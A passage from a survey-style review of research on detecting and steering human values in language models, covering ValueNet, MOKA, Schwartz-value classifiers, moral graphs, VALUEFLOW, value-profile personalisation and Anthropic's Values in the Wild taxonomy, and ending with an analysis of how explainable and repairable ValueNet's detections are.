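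The third problem is that the comparison gave one side more information. Sandra's scores depend on the role labels that Mistral added to the sentences, and the word counts leave those labels out. If all the examples of harm had a Victim, Mistral probably labelled a Victim in its own sentence too, and that label would reveal the category without ValueNet.

A simple control would be to give a classifier the raw list of roles in each sentence. Sandra computes its ten scores from this list, so the scores can group the roles helpfully but can't add information about the sentence. A second control would test whether ValueNet's grouping helps by replacing its ten descriptions with ten of the same lengths, built from randomly chosen roles. If word counts plus these random groups also reached .62, the improvement would be due to Mistral's labels. Lazzari and colleagues ran neither control, though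 they say that their sentences may not represent real ones and that they want to test the method on texts that people have validated.

### MOKA's memory of moral words and cases

*MOKA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses human labels and a different kind of moral knowledge to extract moral events from news articles, including who acted, who was affected and which moral foundations were involved. This can be hard even when the words are plain. In one of the paper's examples, a court "invalidated" the Defense of Marriage Act. The verb sounds harmful, but the decision helped same-sex couples, whom the sentence doesn't mention.

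MOKA starts from Flan-T5, a language model with about 770 million parameters, and adds two sources of knowledge:

- **A memory of 891 moral words** comes from the first two versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Each word has a vector that averages its uses in example sentences from online dictionaries. When the model meets a moral word in an article, it compares the word with the whole memory and mixes the closest entries into its own representation. Zhang and colleagues train it to match "threatening" to the entry for "threaten" and to look up other words that share the same moral label.
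- **Banks of moral scenarios** come from earlier datasets of everyday judgements. For each passage, the program retrieves the three most similar scenarios with their labels, such as "enjoying your life with your family" and "morally good", and adds them to the model's input.

Zhang and colleagues tested the additions separately. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over five runs, for their own collection of news events and for a set of news articles that Hopp and colleagues labelled. The scenarios are from the Social Chemistry dataset.

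| Version | Foundation, own news events | Foundation, second news set | Value or violation, own news events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained on the task | .620 | .254 | .538 |
| With extra training on dictionary sentences | .636 | .273 | .546 |
| With training to use the word memory as well | .640 | .285 | .570 |
| With scenarios only | .641 | .325 | .560 |
| With words and scenarios | .653 | .337 | .581 |

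The full version scores best in every column, so the two kinds of knowledge seem to complement each other. But the source of the gain varies. In the first column, extra training on sentences with moral words accounts for .016 of the total gain of .033, and learning to use the memory adds only .004. In the last column, where the model must distinguish care from harm, learning to use the memory adds .024. That makes some sense, since the entries have separate labels for values and violations.

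On the second news set, counting dictionary words reached an F1 of .330, almost as high as the full version's. Its accuracy was much lower, at .52 compared with .71, so the memory did more than reproduce the dictionary. No test used randomly chosen scenarios, so it is unclear whether the model needed relevant cases or just more practice with moral language.

MOKA's knowledge is structured, with labels for words and verdicts for scenarios, but it isn't an ontology because it has no axioms, no hierarchy of values and no relations between foundations. The program finds entries by similarity, so a reasoner couldn't derive new facts from them. If an editor gave "kindness" both the harm and care labels, nothing would report a conflict.

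The added knowledge helped least with identifying who acted and who was affected, which is the part of the task closest to ValueNet's frames. The versions with one kind of knowledge did best at this, but they improved only slightly on the strongest competing systems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added knowledge doesn't tell the model who the participants are. Descriptions with roles might help more, but MOKA includes none.

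### Do Schwartz's higher-order groups help?

A series of 2026 studies by Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, comes closer to testing a theory of values itself. The studies use the news articles and manifestos that Scharfbillig and colleagues had labelled, machine-translated into English. About half of the 74,231 sentences express no value, and only 6% express more than one. A program must decide which of Schwartz's 19 values, if any, each sentence expresses, and its score is the unweighted mean of its F1 scores for those values.

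In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) began with a filter that doesn't depend on any theory. One model detects whether a sentence expresses any value, and a second identifies particular values only in the sentences that do. Both are DeBERTa models trained on the labelled sentences. The best filtered system scored .313, compared with .311 for DeBERTa without a filter and .320 for DeBERTa with added features from a psychological word list. Averaging three unfiltered models gave .332. Larger language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, scored at most .238 on their own.

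In the next study, Yeste and Rosso built the filter from Schwartz's theory. They used eight broad categories, which correspond to the four higher-order groups, two attitudes and two focuses in ValueNet's Schwartz module. One model predicts which categories a sentence belongs to, and another predicts the individual values. The program then applies a strict rule:

```
keep "stimulation" only if the sentence also belongs to "openness to change"
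```

They compared the best filtered system for each category with the best single model that had no filter. The scores are averages over the values in the category:

| Category | Number of values | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11 | .286 | .271 |
| Self-protection | 10 | .321 | .306 |
| Social focus | 10 | .330 | .326 |
| Personal focus | 9 | .305 | .287 |
| Openness to change | 4 | .240 | .235 |
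| Conservation | 7 | .301 | .297 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | .302 | .307 |
| Self-enhancement | 5 | .338 | .320 |

The filter did better only for self-transcendence, and by an amount that could easily be chance. The unfiltered model was significantly better for growth, self-protection, personal focus and self-enhancement. Yeste and Rosso ran each system only once and advise caution about differences of one or two points, and most differences in the table are that small. But there is no sign of a general benefit, and they conclude that the hierarchy is too brittle to use as a strict rule.

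This is a little surprising because the rule is true of the data. Yeste and Rosso derived the category labels from the value labels, so every sentence labelled with stimulation is also labelled with openness to change. But the filter applies the rule in reverse, rejecting stimulation whenever the first model finds no openness to change. The inference is valid, but its premise is often wrong, since the best model for openness to change had an F1 score of only .34.

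Suppose 100 sentences express stimulation, the value model detects it in 40 of them, and the category model detects openness in 30 of those 40. The filter deletes ten correct answers. It can also delete wrong ones, so precision may rise, but it cannot recover any of the 60 sentences the value model missed. An OWL reasoner would have the same problem if a program fed it the category model's predictions as facts, because it treats every fact as certain.

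Simpler methods worked better. Adjusting the confidence threshold for each value helped in most cases, and averaging several models raised the score for the growth values from .286 to .303. Neither method uses anything from Schwartz's theory beyond the list of values.

### Using the circle as a hint

A program can also treat the theory as a hint that strong evidence can override. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, spaced the 19 values evenly around a circle and computed the distance between each pair, which restores the order that ValueNet's class hierarchy loses. DeBERTa still estimates how strongly a sentence expresses each value. A second step then chooses the set of values with the highest total:

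```
total = evidence for each chosen value
        + up to 0.1 for each pair of close neighbours
        − 0.2 for each pair on opposite sides
```

Evidence is positive if DeBERTa alone would predict the value and negative if it wouldn't. For example, a sentence might have evidence of 0.50 for dominance, 0.10 for universal concern and −0.05 for resources. Dominance and resources are neighbours, and universal concern is across the circle from both.

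| Chosen values | Total |
|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.50 |
| Dominance and concern | 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Dominance and resources | 0.50 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.55 |

DeBERTa alone would predict dominance and concern, but the second step replaces concern with resources. If the evidence for concern had been 0.40, the second step would have kept it. Yeste and Rosso report real corrections that add or remove values, such as removing two self-transcendence values from a sentence that annotators had labelled only with dominance.

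Such changes were rare and didn't improve the score overall. The second step altered about 2.5% of the test sentences, and the mean F1 went from .2934 to .2943, a difference well within chance. Part of the reason the score didn't drop is that Yeste and Rosso only considered settings that kept F1 nearly unchanged on a separate set of sentences.

The predictions did improve on a measure of how well they fit the circle, with fewer errors on the far side from the right answer. This measure barely improved with a circle that had the values in random order, or with a network of values that tend to occur together in the training sentences, so the true order matters for this result. But the measure is built from Schwartz's circle, so it favours a method that rewards neighbours on that circle. Judged against the annotators' labels, which are the independent standard, the predictions were no better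 than before.

Yeste and Rosso also used the circle during training to penalise DeBERTa more for errors farther from the right value. The model scored .2958 with this penalty and .2934 without it. It scored .2949 with a randomly ordered circle, so the small gain isn't good evidence for the theory.

The sentences may partly explain this, because 94% of them express one value or none, and knowing that two values are compatible or opposed is mainly useful when a text expresses both. The circle would apply more often in longer texts, or in arguments where people weigh one value against another.

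### Giving the theory to a language model

Researchers can give larger models a theory in the prompt. In the same study, Yeste and Rosso gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model from 2024, definitions of the 19 values and asked it to label the sentences. A second prompt also described the circle, in which nearby values are usually compatible and opposite ones usually conflict.

| Prompt | Mean F1 over the 19 values | Values reported per sentence |
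|---|---|---|
| Definitions | .243 | 1.07 |
| Definitions and the circle | .240 | 1.50 |

The description of the circle made the model report more values, although it was already reporting too many compared with the annotators, who had marked an average of only 0.58 per sentence. Perhaps the remark about compatible neighbours led it to add them. Its answers fit the circle better, as DeBERTa's had, but again they didn't match the annotators' any better. Both prompts scored well below DeBERTa's .293, which is to be expected, since DeBERTa had been trained on nearly 45,000 labelled sentences and Qwen on none.

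Retrieval had better results. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, wrote a knowledge base of 58 short texts:

- 19 define one value each.
- 25 give practical guidance, such as how to distinguish personal from societal security.
- 14 describe contrasts or relations between values.

For each sentence, a program found the two most similar texts and added them to the model's input. This raised the scores of two sizes of DeBERTa and of three language models with 12 to 123 billion parameters, whether the input otherwise contained only the sentence, its neighbouring sentences or the whole document. The retrieved texts helped the language models even though their prompts already contained a one-line definition of every value.

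Yeste and Rosso then replaced the retrieved texts with random ones from the same knowledge base. They conclude that the language models benefited from getting relevant texts, while DeBERTa benefited from any exposure to the knowledge base. Because a random text takes up about as much of the prompt as a relevant one, a longer prompt is unlikely to be the whole reason for the language models' gain.

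Yeste and Rosso call the knowledge base's content a "value ontology", but it is prose, with no axioms or links that a reasoner could use. Most of it concerns single values or practical distinctions. The experiment supports giving a model good guidance written for annotators, but it does not show whether the 14 texts about relations contributed anything. *EAVIT* (2025) similarly relies on definitions alone. A small model learns to reflect on the definitions and picks out likely values, and a large language model then chooses among them.

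#### What do the models already know?

An ontology may add little to a model that already distinguishes the values. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines the internal representations of open language models, using a simple classifier for each of the six moral pairs to find the matching direction in the model's internal space. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Directions for moral dilemmas were partly combinations of the directions for the foundations involved.

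So the models have something like separate concepts of care, fairness and the rest, but they may not relate these concepts the way Moral Foundations Theory does. The theory puts the foundations that protect individuals, such as care, in one group and those that bind communities, such as loyalty, in another. The study found no evidence of this division and attributes the pattern instead to the statistics of the training text. The test was weak, however, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

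If this is right, an ontology's definitions are mostly redundant for such models, but its links could add new information. The circle was a set of such links, though, and it didn't improve Qwen's agreement with annotators. A model can learn how a theory relates two values and still fail to identify whether a particular sentence expresses either.

### Which control would settle the question?

None of these experiments gave a language model ValueNet's axioms, or the conclusions that a reasoner draws from them. The large models in the tests of Schwartz's values also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones might make better use of an ontology, or might need it even less. A good experiment would use one current model, one set of texts that people have labelled, and three prompts of equal length:

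| Prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Definitions of the values, plus further plain explanation |
| B | The same definitions, plus the ontology's links |
| C | The same definitions, plus the same number of links with the values shuffled |

In prompt C, for example, "conservation is opposed to openness to change" might become "conservation is opposed to tradition". If B beats A, the links help more than the same amount of ordinary prose. If B also beats C, the benefit depends on the links being correct, not just on the prompt being tidier.

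The comparison with C would be misleading without A. Current models are trained on a lot of text about Schwartz's theory, so false links could conflict with that training and lower a model's score. The true links would then look helpful even if they had added nothing. The experiment could include a fourth prompt that replaces the links with a reasoner's conclusions about the particular text, to test whether the model can draw those conclusions itself.

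The set of texts should include many that express several values, and pairs in which the roles make the difference, such as the sentences about organizing and banning a protest. An ontology of frames is most likely to help with these, so a set consisting mostly of sentences with one value or none would hardly test it.

Researchers could get around the model's prior knowledge by inventing a small set of values with unfamiliar names, defining how the values are related, and training people to label texts with them. The model can't have read about this theory, so shuffled links wouldn't contradict anything it had learned. If it still performed better with the true links, that would be much better evidence that it was using them.

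## Can a graph of values guide what a language model says?

A detector can find several values in a request for advice, but a language model answering the request must also select which of them its reply should follow. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six families of language models. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explained which should come first when these aims conflict.

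A moral graph is meant to provide priorities among values. Its nodes are values that people have stated, and its links record which value people judge wiser in a given context.

### From an interview to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that someone uses in making choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

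They record each value on a card with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. This makes the values much more specific than the classes in ValueNet. "Honesty", for example, becomes at least three cards. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and a third about whether one's words feel true to oneself.

Few people describe their values this way unprompted, so a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews them. Participants choose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants then say what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made, or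 about someone they admire and what that person paid attention to. It then drafts a card, which the participant can correct. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

In the published transcript, the participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would encourage people of other faiths to follow a false god. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with this participant, who then accepted it for fellow Christians. But according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the project aimed for a single model that would work for people of all political views. The participant had therefore agreed to a narrower use of the card than the project intended.

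### Which value is wiser?

In this method, one value is wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with further concerns.

To collect these judgements, GPT-4 writes short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the program adds a link from the first value to the second. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more effective way to reach it. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because neither value clarifies the other.

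The program then runs PageRank over the links for each context to find the winner. For a small example, take the real link from discipline to curiosity and add an invented third value, guided exploration, which gives a child some structure for following an interest. Suppose that 30 of 40 readers judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and 12 of 15 judge guided exploration wiser than curiosity:

```
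discipline → curiosity → guided exploration
```

The walker follows links towards wiser values. With probability 0.2 it jumps to one of the three values at random, and it always does so from guided exploration, which has no outgoing link. (Klingefjord and colleagues don't give the probability they used.) If *b* is the share that each value receives from random jumps, the scores are

```
b          = (0.2 + 0.8 × guided) / 3
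discipline = b
curiosity  = b + 0.8 × discipline
guided     = b + 0.8 × curiosity
```

| Value | Votes for it as the wiser value | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | .19 |
| Curiosity | 30 | .34 |
| Guided exploration | 12 | .47 |

Curiosity has the most votes, but only because more people read the story in which it was the wiser value. Guided exploration ranks first under PageRank because curiosity passes on most of its score. Nobody compared guided exploration with discipline, so the ranking relies on the assumption that "wiser than" is transitive.

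The scores in this example don't depend on the size of each majority. They would be the same if only 21 of the 40 readers had preferred curiosity. If a majority also judged discipline wiser than guided exploration, the links would form a circle and all three values would tie at .33. The real graph had one small circle like this, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its links. They suggest that such cases may call for separate models for different people, or an ordinary vote.

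### What did the participants think?

The trial involved 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph with 85 values and 100 links.

Of the participants surveyed, 89% felt well represented by the process. Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. Two comparison groups of 300 people each voted on short written statements instead, and they rated that process lower on every question that Klingefjord and colleagues considered relevant to legitimacy.

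This is good evidence that people liked the process, but it doesn't show that the links are right. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of value sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. To test this, researchers could give half the readers a story that goes from discipline to curiosity and the other half an equally well-written one that goes from curiosity to discipline. If most readers in each half saw a gain in wisdom, the link would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the readers' values.

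They also report that the graph can highlight the values of people with relevant experience. A program found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants stated "Informed Autonomy" most often, in 22% of the conversations. As the program added links from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is the best evidence that the links add information to the votes, but it covers only one value on one topic.

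### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues left model training for future work. They suggest identifying the context of a conversation, looking up the winning card for that context, and having people or another model rate possible replies by how well they follow the card. In their demonstration, GPT-4 received suitable cards in its prompt while one of the researchers chatted with it. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The closing report on the grant's page contains no results.

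A model followed in 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*. Its model card describes an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to mark the parts of its replies that a particular consideration inspired. But the training data was synthetic, and a language model worked out what to pay attention to in each conversation. The training therefore used the idea of the cards but not the participants' judgements about which were wiser. The model has no accompanying paper.

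No published model appears to have been trained on the participants' graph. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems need structured models of value, because preferences leave out people's reasons and plain text has no fixed structure. Their examples include the kind of value used in the moral graph, but they describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

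### Measuring how strongly a reply expresses a value

A moral graph selects a value but doesn't set how strongly a reply should express it. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) try to control this strength and measure the result. They cover Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory, a list of duties and a list of rights.

They first arrange each theory as a hierarchy and sort texts into it. At each level, seven language models vote on which branch a text belongs to. The text moves down if at least five agree or one branch leads by two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an option, and people settle what remains. A text about looking after a sick friend might end up with this path:

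```
self-transcendence → benevolence → caring
```

Kim and colleagues then train an embedding model to place texts closer together if their paths share more steps and they take the same side, for or against the value. They use 274 general situations, such as helping others, as shared reference points to connect the four theories. The new model orders pairs of texts more in line with the hierarchy than either the model they started from or an earlier value embedding. Because they trained it to do this, the result shows that a model can learn the hierarchy, but not that the hierarchy is correct.

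The second component measures intensity on a scale from −10 to 10. Asking a language model for a number turned out to be unreliable, with different models disagreeing about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases. Comparing texts reduced this to 29%. For each value, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 texts, had language models compare them, mostly in pairs, and estimated scores that would make the observed rankings likely:

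```
probability that A ranks above B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)
```

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of texts A and B before rescaling. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, A should rank higher 73% of the time. To score a new reply, a judge model ranks it among five of these texts and repeats this with two more sets. People's choices between pairs of texts matched the database's order 85% of the time.

The program estimates each value's scores separately, so a score of 6 for hedonism isn't necessarily as strong as a 6 for conformity.

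### Steering towards several values at once

Kim and colleagues used this scale to test ten language models, all released by 2025, on 500 questions. The prompt told a model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their answers least, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among those that changed their answers most.

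Prompts that named several values had less predictable effects:

| Instruction | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Value two similar things | Both rise, roughly in the requested proportion |
| Strongly reject two opposed things | One falls a lot, while the other falls slightly or even rises |
| Strongly value one thing, with weaker or negative targets for four others | The first dominates, and the negative targets mostly weaken values without reversing them |
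| Strongly value universalism and strongly reject benevolence | Universalism prevails, and benevolence moves towards neutral |

In the second row, conformity fell sharply while hedonism barely moved. Comparing the sizes of those changes is risky because the two values have separate scales. But a rise in a value that the prompt was meant to lower shows that the instruction failed, even without a common scale.

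These patterns roughly match Schwartz's circle, although no program imposed it. The prompts only named the values, so the models must have learned these tendencies from their training text. The hierarchy was more directly useful in another test. Kim and colleagues steered models towards benevolence by asking for its parts, caring and dependability, and this worked about as well as asking for benevolence itself.

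They also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups and used them to predict the groups' most common answers to opinion questions. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and by about two points for two other models. But the profiles came from a 5% sample of the opinion data, which the simpler prompt didn't include, so the gain could come from knowing some of the group's opinions rather than from expressing them as values. A fairer baseline would give the model the sampled answers as plain examples.

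### Advice that fits one person's values

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) work with individuals instead of groups of people. They took profiles from 959 Americans who had completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and selected 152 that differed as much as possible from one another. They also had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, using 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups.

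For each request, a program multiplies how important a value is to the person by how relevant it is to the request. Importance is relative to the person's own average, so it can be negative. Suppose that someone asks whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from an ageing parent:

| Value | Importance | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Personal security | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
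| Caring | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Tradition | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The program selects the top two, achievement and personal security. Tradition matters most to this person but has no bearing on the request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then steer the model in up to three ways:

- **Prompting** names the selected values, along with relevant values that matter less to the person, such as caring in this case.
- **Activation steering** changes the model's internal state as it writes. For each value, a program finds the direction that separates the model's states for replies that express the value from those for replies that don't. It then adds the directions for the two selected values.
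- **Fine-tuning** trains a small add-on to the model for each value, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

A language model rated the values in each reply, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's profile, using only the values relevant to the request. Another model rated the reply's logic from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, with about 20,000 replies for each personalised method:

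| Method | Correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | .13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | .13 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | .29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | .37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | .34 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values | .48 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning | .38 | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values | .52 | 3.41 |

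Demographic details such as party and age did not help, so they were no substitute for asking people about their values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage of selected values over the full list to a focus on relevant values and to the contrast between high and low priorities, which tells the model what to play down. The contrast seems to matter more than the focus. When they removed the lower-priority values from the prompt, in a test with half as many replies, the correlation fell from .36 to .30, almost the same as with the full list.

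People noticed a smaller difference than these correlations might suggest. In a separate study, 51 participants rated the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in the prompted model's replies and 4.44 in ordinary replies. That study didn't include fine-tuning, which had the largest effect in the automatic ratings. Human raters did score the logic of the fine-tuned replies, and gave it 3.88, higher than the language model's 3.41.

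#### What the circle contributes

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose Schwartz's theory partly because its circle encodes trade-offs between values. They expect a push towards one value to move the reply towards neighbouring values too, and away from opposing ones. But the program combines directions by adding them, without using the circle. If the directions for two opposed values pointed exactly opposite ways with equal strength, they would cancel out and leave the model unsteered. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that values in tension may partly cancel.

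The circle was used mainly to write the requests. Taking values from different groups makes a conflict more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because some of the groups are neighbours on the circle. Language models therefore checked each request and discarded those without a real conflict.

Replies matched the profile least well for people who put self-enhancement values such as power first, and best for those who put self-transcendence first. The circle doesn't explain this difference either, since Schwartz's theory treats no position on it as better than another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' existing training makes caring, cautious advice easier to produce.

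### A taxonomy built from a model's replies

The systems above start with people's values and try to influence a model. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead build a taxonomy of values from what Anthropic's Claude models had already said. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts.

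Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values in Claude's replies. If a user complained about a job that didn't match its description and Claude suggested taking the initiative to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers agreed with the labels they checked 98.8% of the time.

To organise the values, a program turned each label into a vector and grouped similar ones with *k*-means, which assigns every item to the group with the nearest centre. Repeating this gave four levels:

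```
3,307 values → 266 clusters → 26 clusters → 5 clusters
```

The top five clusters are practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. All of Schwartz's values seem to have equivalents in the taxonomy. A language model presumably could have sorted the labels into his categories instead, but much would have been lost, because few theories of human values have a place for "logical coherence", and practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the values Claude expressed. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23% of the conversations and "professionalism" in almost as many.

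Huang and colleagues also measured which values went with which tasks. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 observations, of which 1,000 are of "healthy boundaries" and 2,000 come from relationship advice. If the two were unrelated, about 20 observations would combine them. If 60 do, the strength of the association is

```
(60 − 20) / √(20 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 9.1
```

Anything above 4.33 counted as significant in the study. In the real data, "healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with questions about controversial events. When users expressed "deception" as a value, Claude tended to respond with "honesty" or "ethical integrity".

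A taxonomy like this describes a model's behaviour rather than steering it, but developers can use it to check the results of training. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" led Huang and colleagues to conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards. The main weakness is that a Claude model did the labelling, and a model trained to be helpful may overcount helpfulness. The labels are also short English phrases, even for conversations in other languages.

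### How do these structures compare with OWL ontologies?

None of these systems uses logical inference in the sense that a ValueNet reasoner does:

| Structure | What its links mean | What a program does with them |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet's OWL modules | Class membership, opposition, attitude and focus | Derives new facts and reports contradictions |
| Moral graph | Most readers judged one value wiser in a context | Ranks values with PageRank |
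| VALUEFLOW's hierarchy | One value is part of a broader one | Trains an embedding model to place similar texts together |
| Schwartz profiles | Values belong to groups on a circle | Chooses conflicting pairs for the test requests |
| Values in the Wild | Labels have similar vectors | Groups them for people to browse |

The moral graph comes closest, since PageRank lets a judgement about two values affect a third. An editor could express this in OWL by declaring "wiser than" transitive, with a separate relation for each context. A reasoner would then infer that guided exploration is wiser than discipline. If the links between three values formed a circle, it would also infer that each value is wiser than itself, and a query could find the problem. PageRank would only return three equal scores. However, the reasoner would treat a narrow majority's opinion as a fact, and it could not rank values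 that no chain of links connects.

The lighter structures also avoid the problem that patriotism caused in ValueNet. *K*-means puts each label in exactly one cluster at each level, so no label can inherit conflicting properties from two parents. But "patient autonomy" then can't be both a protective and a personal value, and the taxonomy can't record that honesty is opposed to deception, although Claude's replies contain good evidence that it is.

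These results seem to be due mostly to the data rather than the graph structure. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's gains depend on questionnaire answers, a relevance rating for each request and example replies for each value. Their program could use any list of well-defined values in the same way. Kim and colleagues' steering prompts need the names and strengths of values but not the hierarchy, and their intensity scores come from comparisons between texts. In the moral graph, the links decide which value wins, but only the rise of "Informed Autonomy" suggests that they improve on a count of votes.

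A direct test of the moral graph would take fairly little work. Researchers could give one current model the same questions with each of three cards: the PageRank winner for the context, the card with the most votes, and a card chosen at random from those that participants wrote for that context. People who hadn't seen the cards would then compare the replies. If the winner's replies were no better than the random card's, collecting the links between values would not be worthwhile, though the interviews might still be.

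## Are value ontologies easier to explain and correct than language models?

A value graph might be worth building even if it didn't improve a model's replies, because people could check how it reached its answers. Asprino and colleagues call their detector "fully explainable" because it records the trigger behind every value it finds. That description combines three claims:

- The trace shows what actually produced the answer.
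- What produced the answer is also a good reason for it.
- Anyone who finds a bad reason can fix it by editing the graph.

The first claim can be true when the others are false. Two cases that ValueNet's builders published show how.

### A comment about Macron and a tweet about Paris

The Reddit comment about the theft of Emmanuel Macron's data refers to an attempt to "change the course of a national election". De Giorgis and Gangemi report what led the detector to each of the five values it found:

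| Value | Path from the text | Is it a good reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | "expose" → the frame for revealing a secret | Yes |
| Risk | "dangerous" → the frame for risky situations | Only if Risk means danger, not a taste for it |
| Learning | "course" → a course of study | No |
| Rigor | "act of dishonesty" → the frame for laws | No |
| Loyalty | "dishonest" → the frame for candidness; "national" → its first sense in WordNet | No for "dishonest", and hardly for "national" |

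The graph is very useful as a record of what happened. De Giorgis and Gangemi point out that Loyalty and Betrayal would look inconsistent side by side in a flat table, whereas the graph explains why both are there. That explanation also shows that Loyalty is probably a mistake.

The record also starts at FRED's output, so it shows that FRED interpreted "course" as a course of study, but not why. Since FRED is partly statistical, that step may be no easier to explain than a learned model's output.

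In the tweet about the Paris attacks, FRED linked "Muslims" to the right DBpedia entry, so the trigger alone caused the false detection of Purity. The trace accurately shows why Purity was detected, but the reason is poor, because the tweet mentions Muslims as victims of murder. The trace for the correct label, Harm, is also slightly odd, because it includes the noun "murder" although the tweet uses the verb.

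### What would a repair change elsewhere?

FRED chose the wrong sense of "course", so editing ValueNet can't properly fix the error. The trigger itself is correct, and without it the detector would miss Learning in a comment by someone who had signed up for a first-aid course. Replacing FRED with its more accurate successor might help, but it would also change the graphs of many other sentences, and the builders would have to recheck them all. The mistake with Rigor probably happened because FRED similarly took "act" to mean a statute.

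Loyalty is more complicated. In simplified form, these are the facts behind it:

```
dishonest        evokes     Candidness
Candidness       triggers   Loyalty
national-adj-1   triggers   Loyalty
```

Deleting the second line would stop "dishonest" from triggering Loyalty, but it would also affect every other word that evokes the frame, presumably including "candid". The comment would still get the Loyalty label because of "national".

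The underlying problem is missing polarity. The frame is about how candid someone is, so a word and its opposite can both evoke it. A better repair would record which end of the scale each word belongs to, so that "dishonest" could trigger Betrayal instead. Framester already has this kind of information for verbs such as "steal", but extending it to adjectives would take much longer than deleting a line.

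For Purity, an editor could delete the fact about Muslims. But if the graph also lists Christians or Hindus as triggers, the detector would treat otherwise identical tweets differently depending on the religion they mention, so the editor should decide about all the groups together. Another option is a rule that ignores a religious group when it fills the role of victim. This would fix the Paris tweet, but the detector might then miss Purity in a report of an attack on people at prayer, which many readers would see as a desecration.

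Deleting a bad trigger can even lower the detector's score. On the tweets that Asprino and colleagues tested, the detector's precision for purity was .18 and its recall was .20. The counts below fit those figures but are otherwise invented. Suppose that 200 of the detections depend entirely on the entry for Muslims, and that 30 of those are right:

| | Detections | Correct detections | True cases | F1 |
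|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 1,000 | 180 | 900 | .19 |
| Without it | 800 | 150 | 900 | .18 |

The edit removes 170 wrong detections, but it also removes 30 correct ones, so F1 still falls. Deleting a trigger raises F1 only if the proportion of its detections that are correct is less than half the current F1, or about 9% here. Someone who edited the graph only to raise F1 would therefore keep a trigger even if 85% of its detections were wrong.

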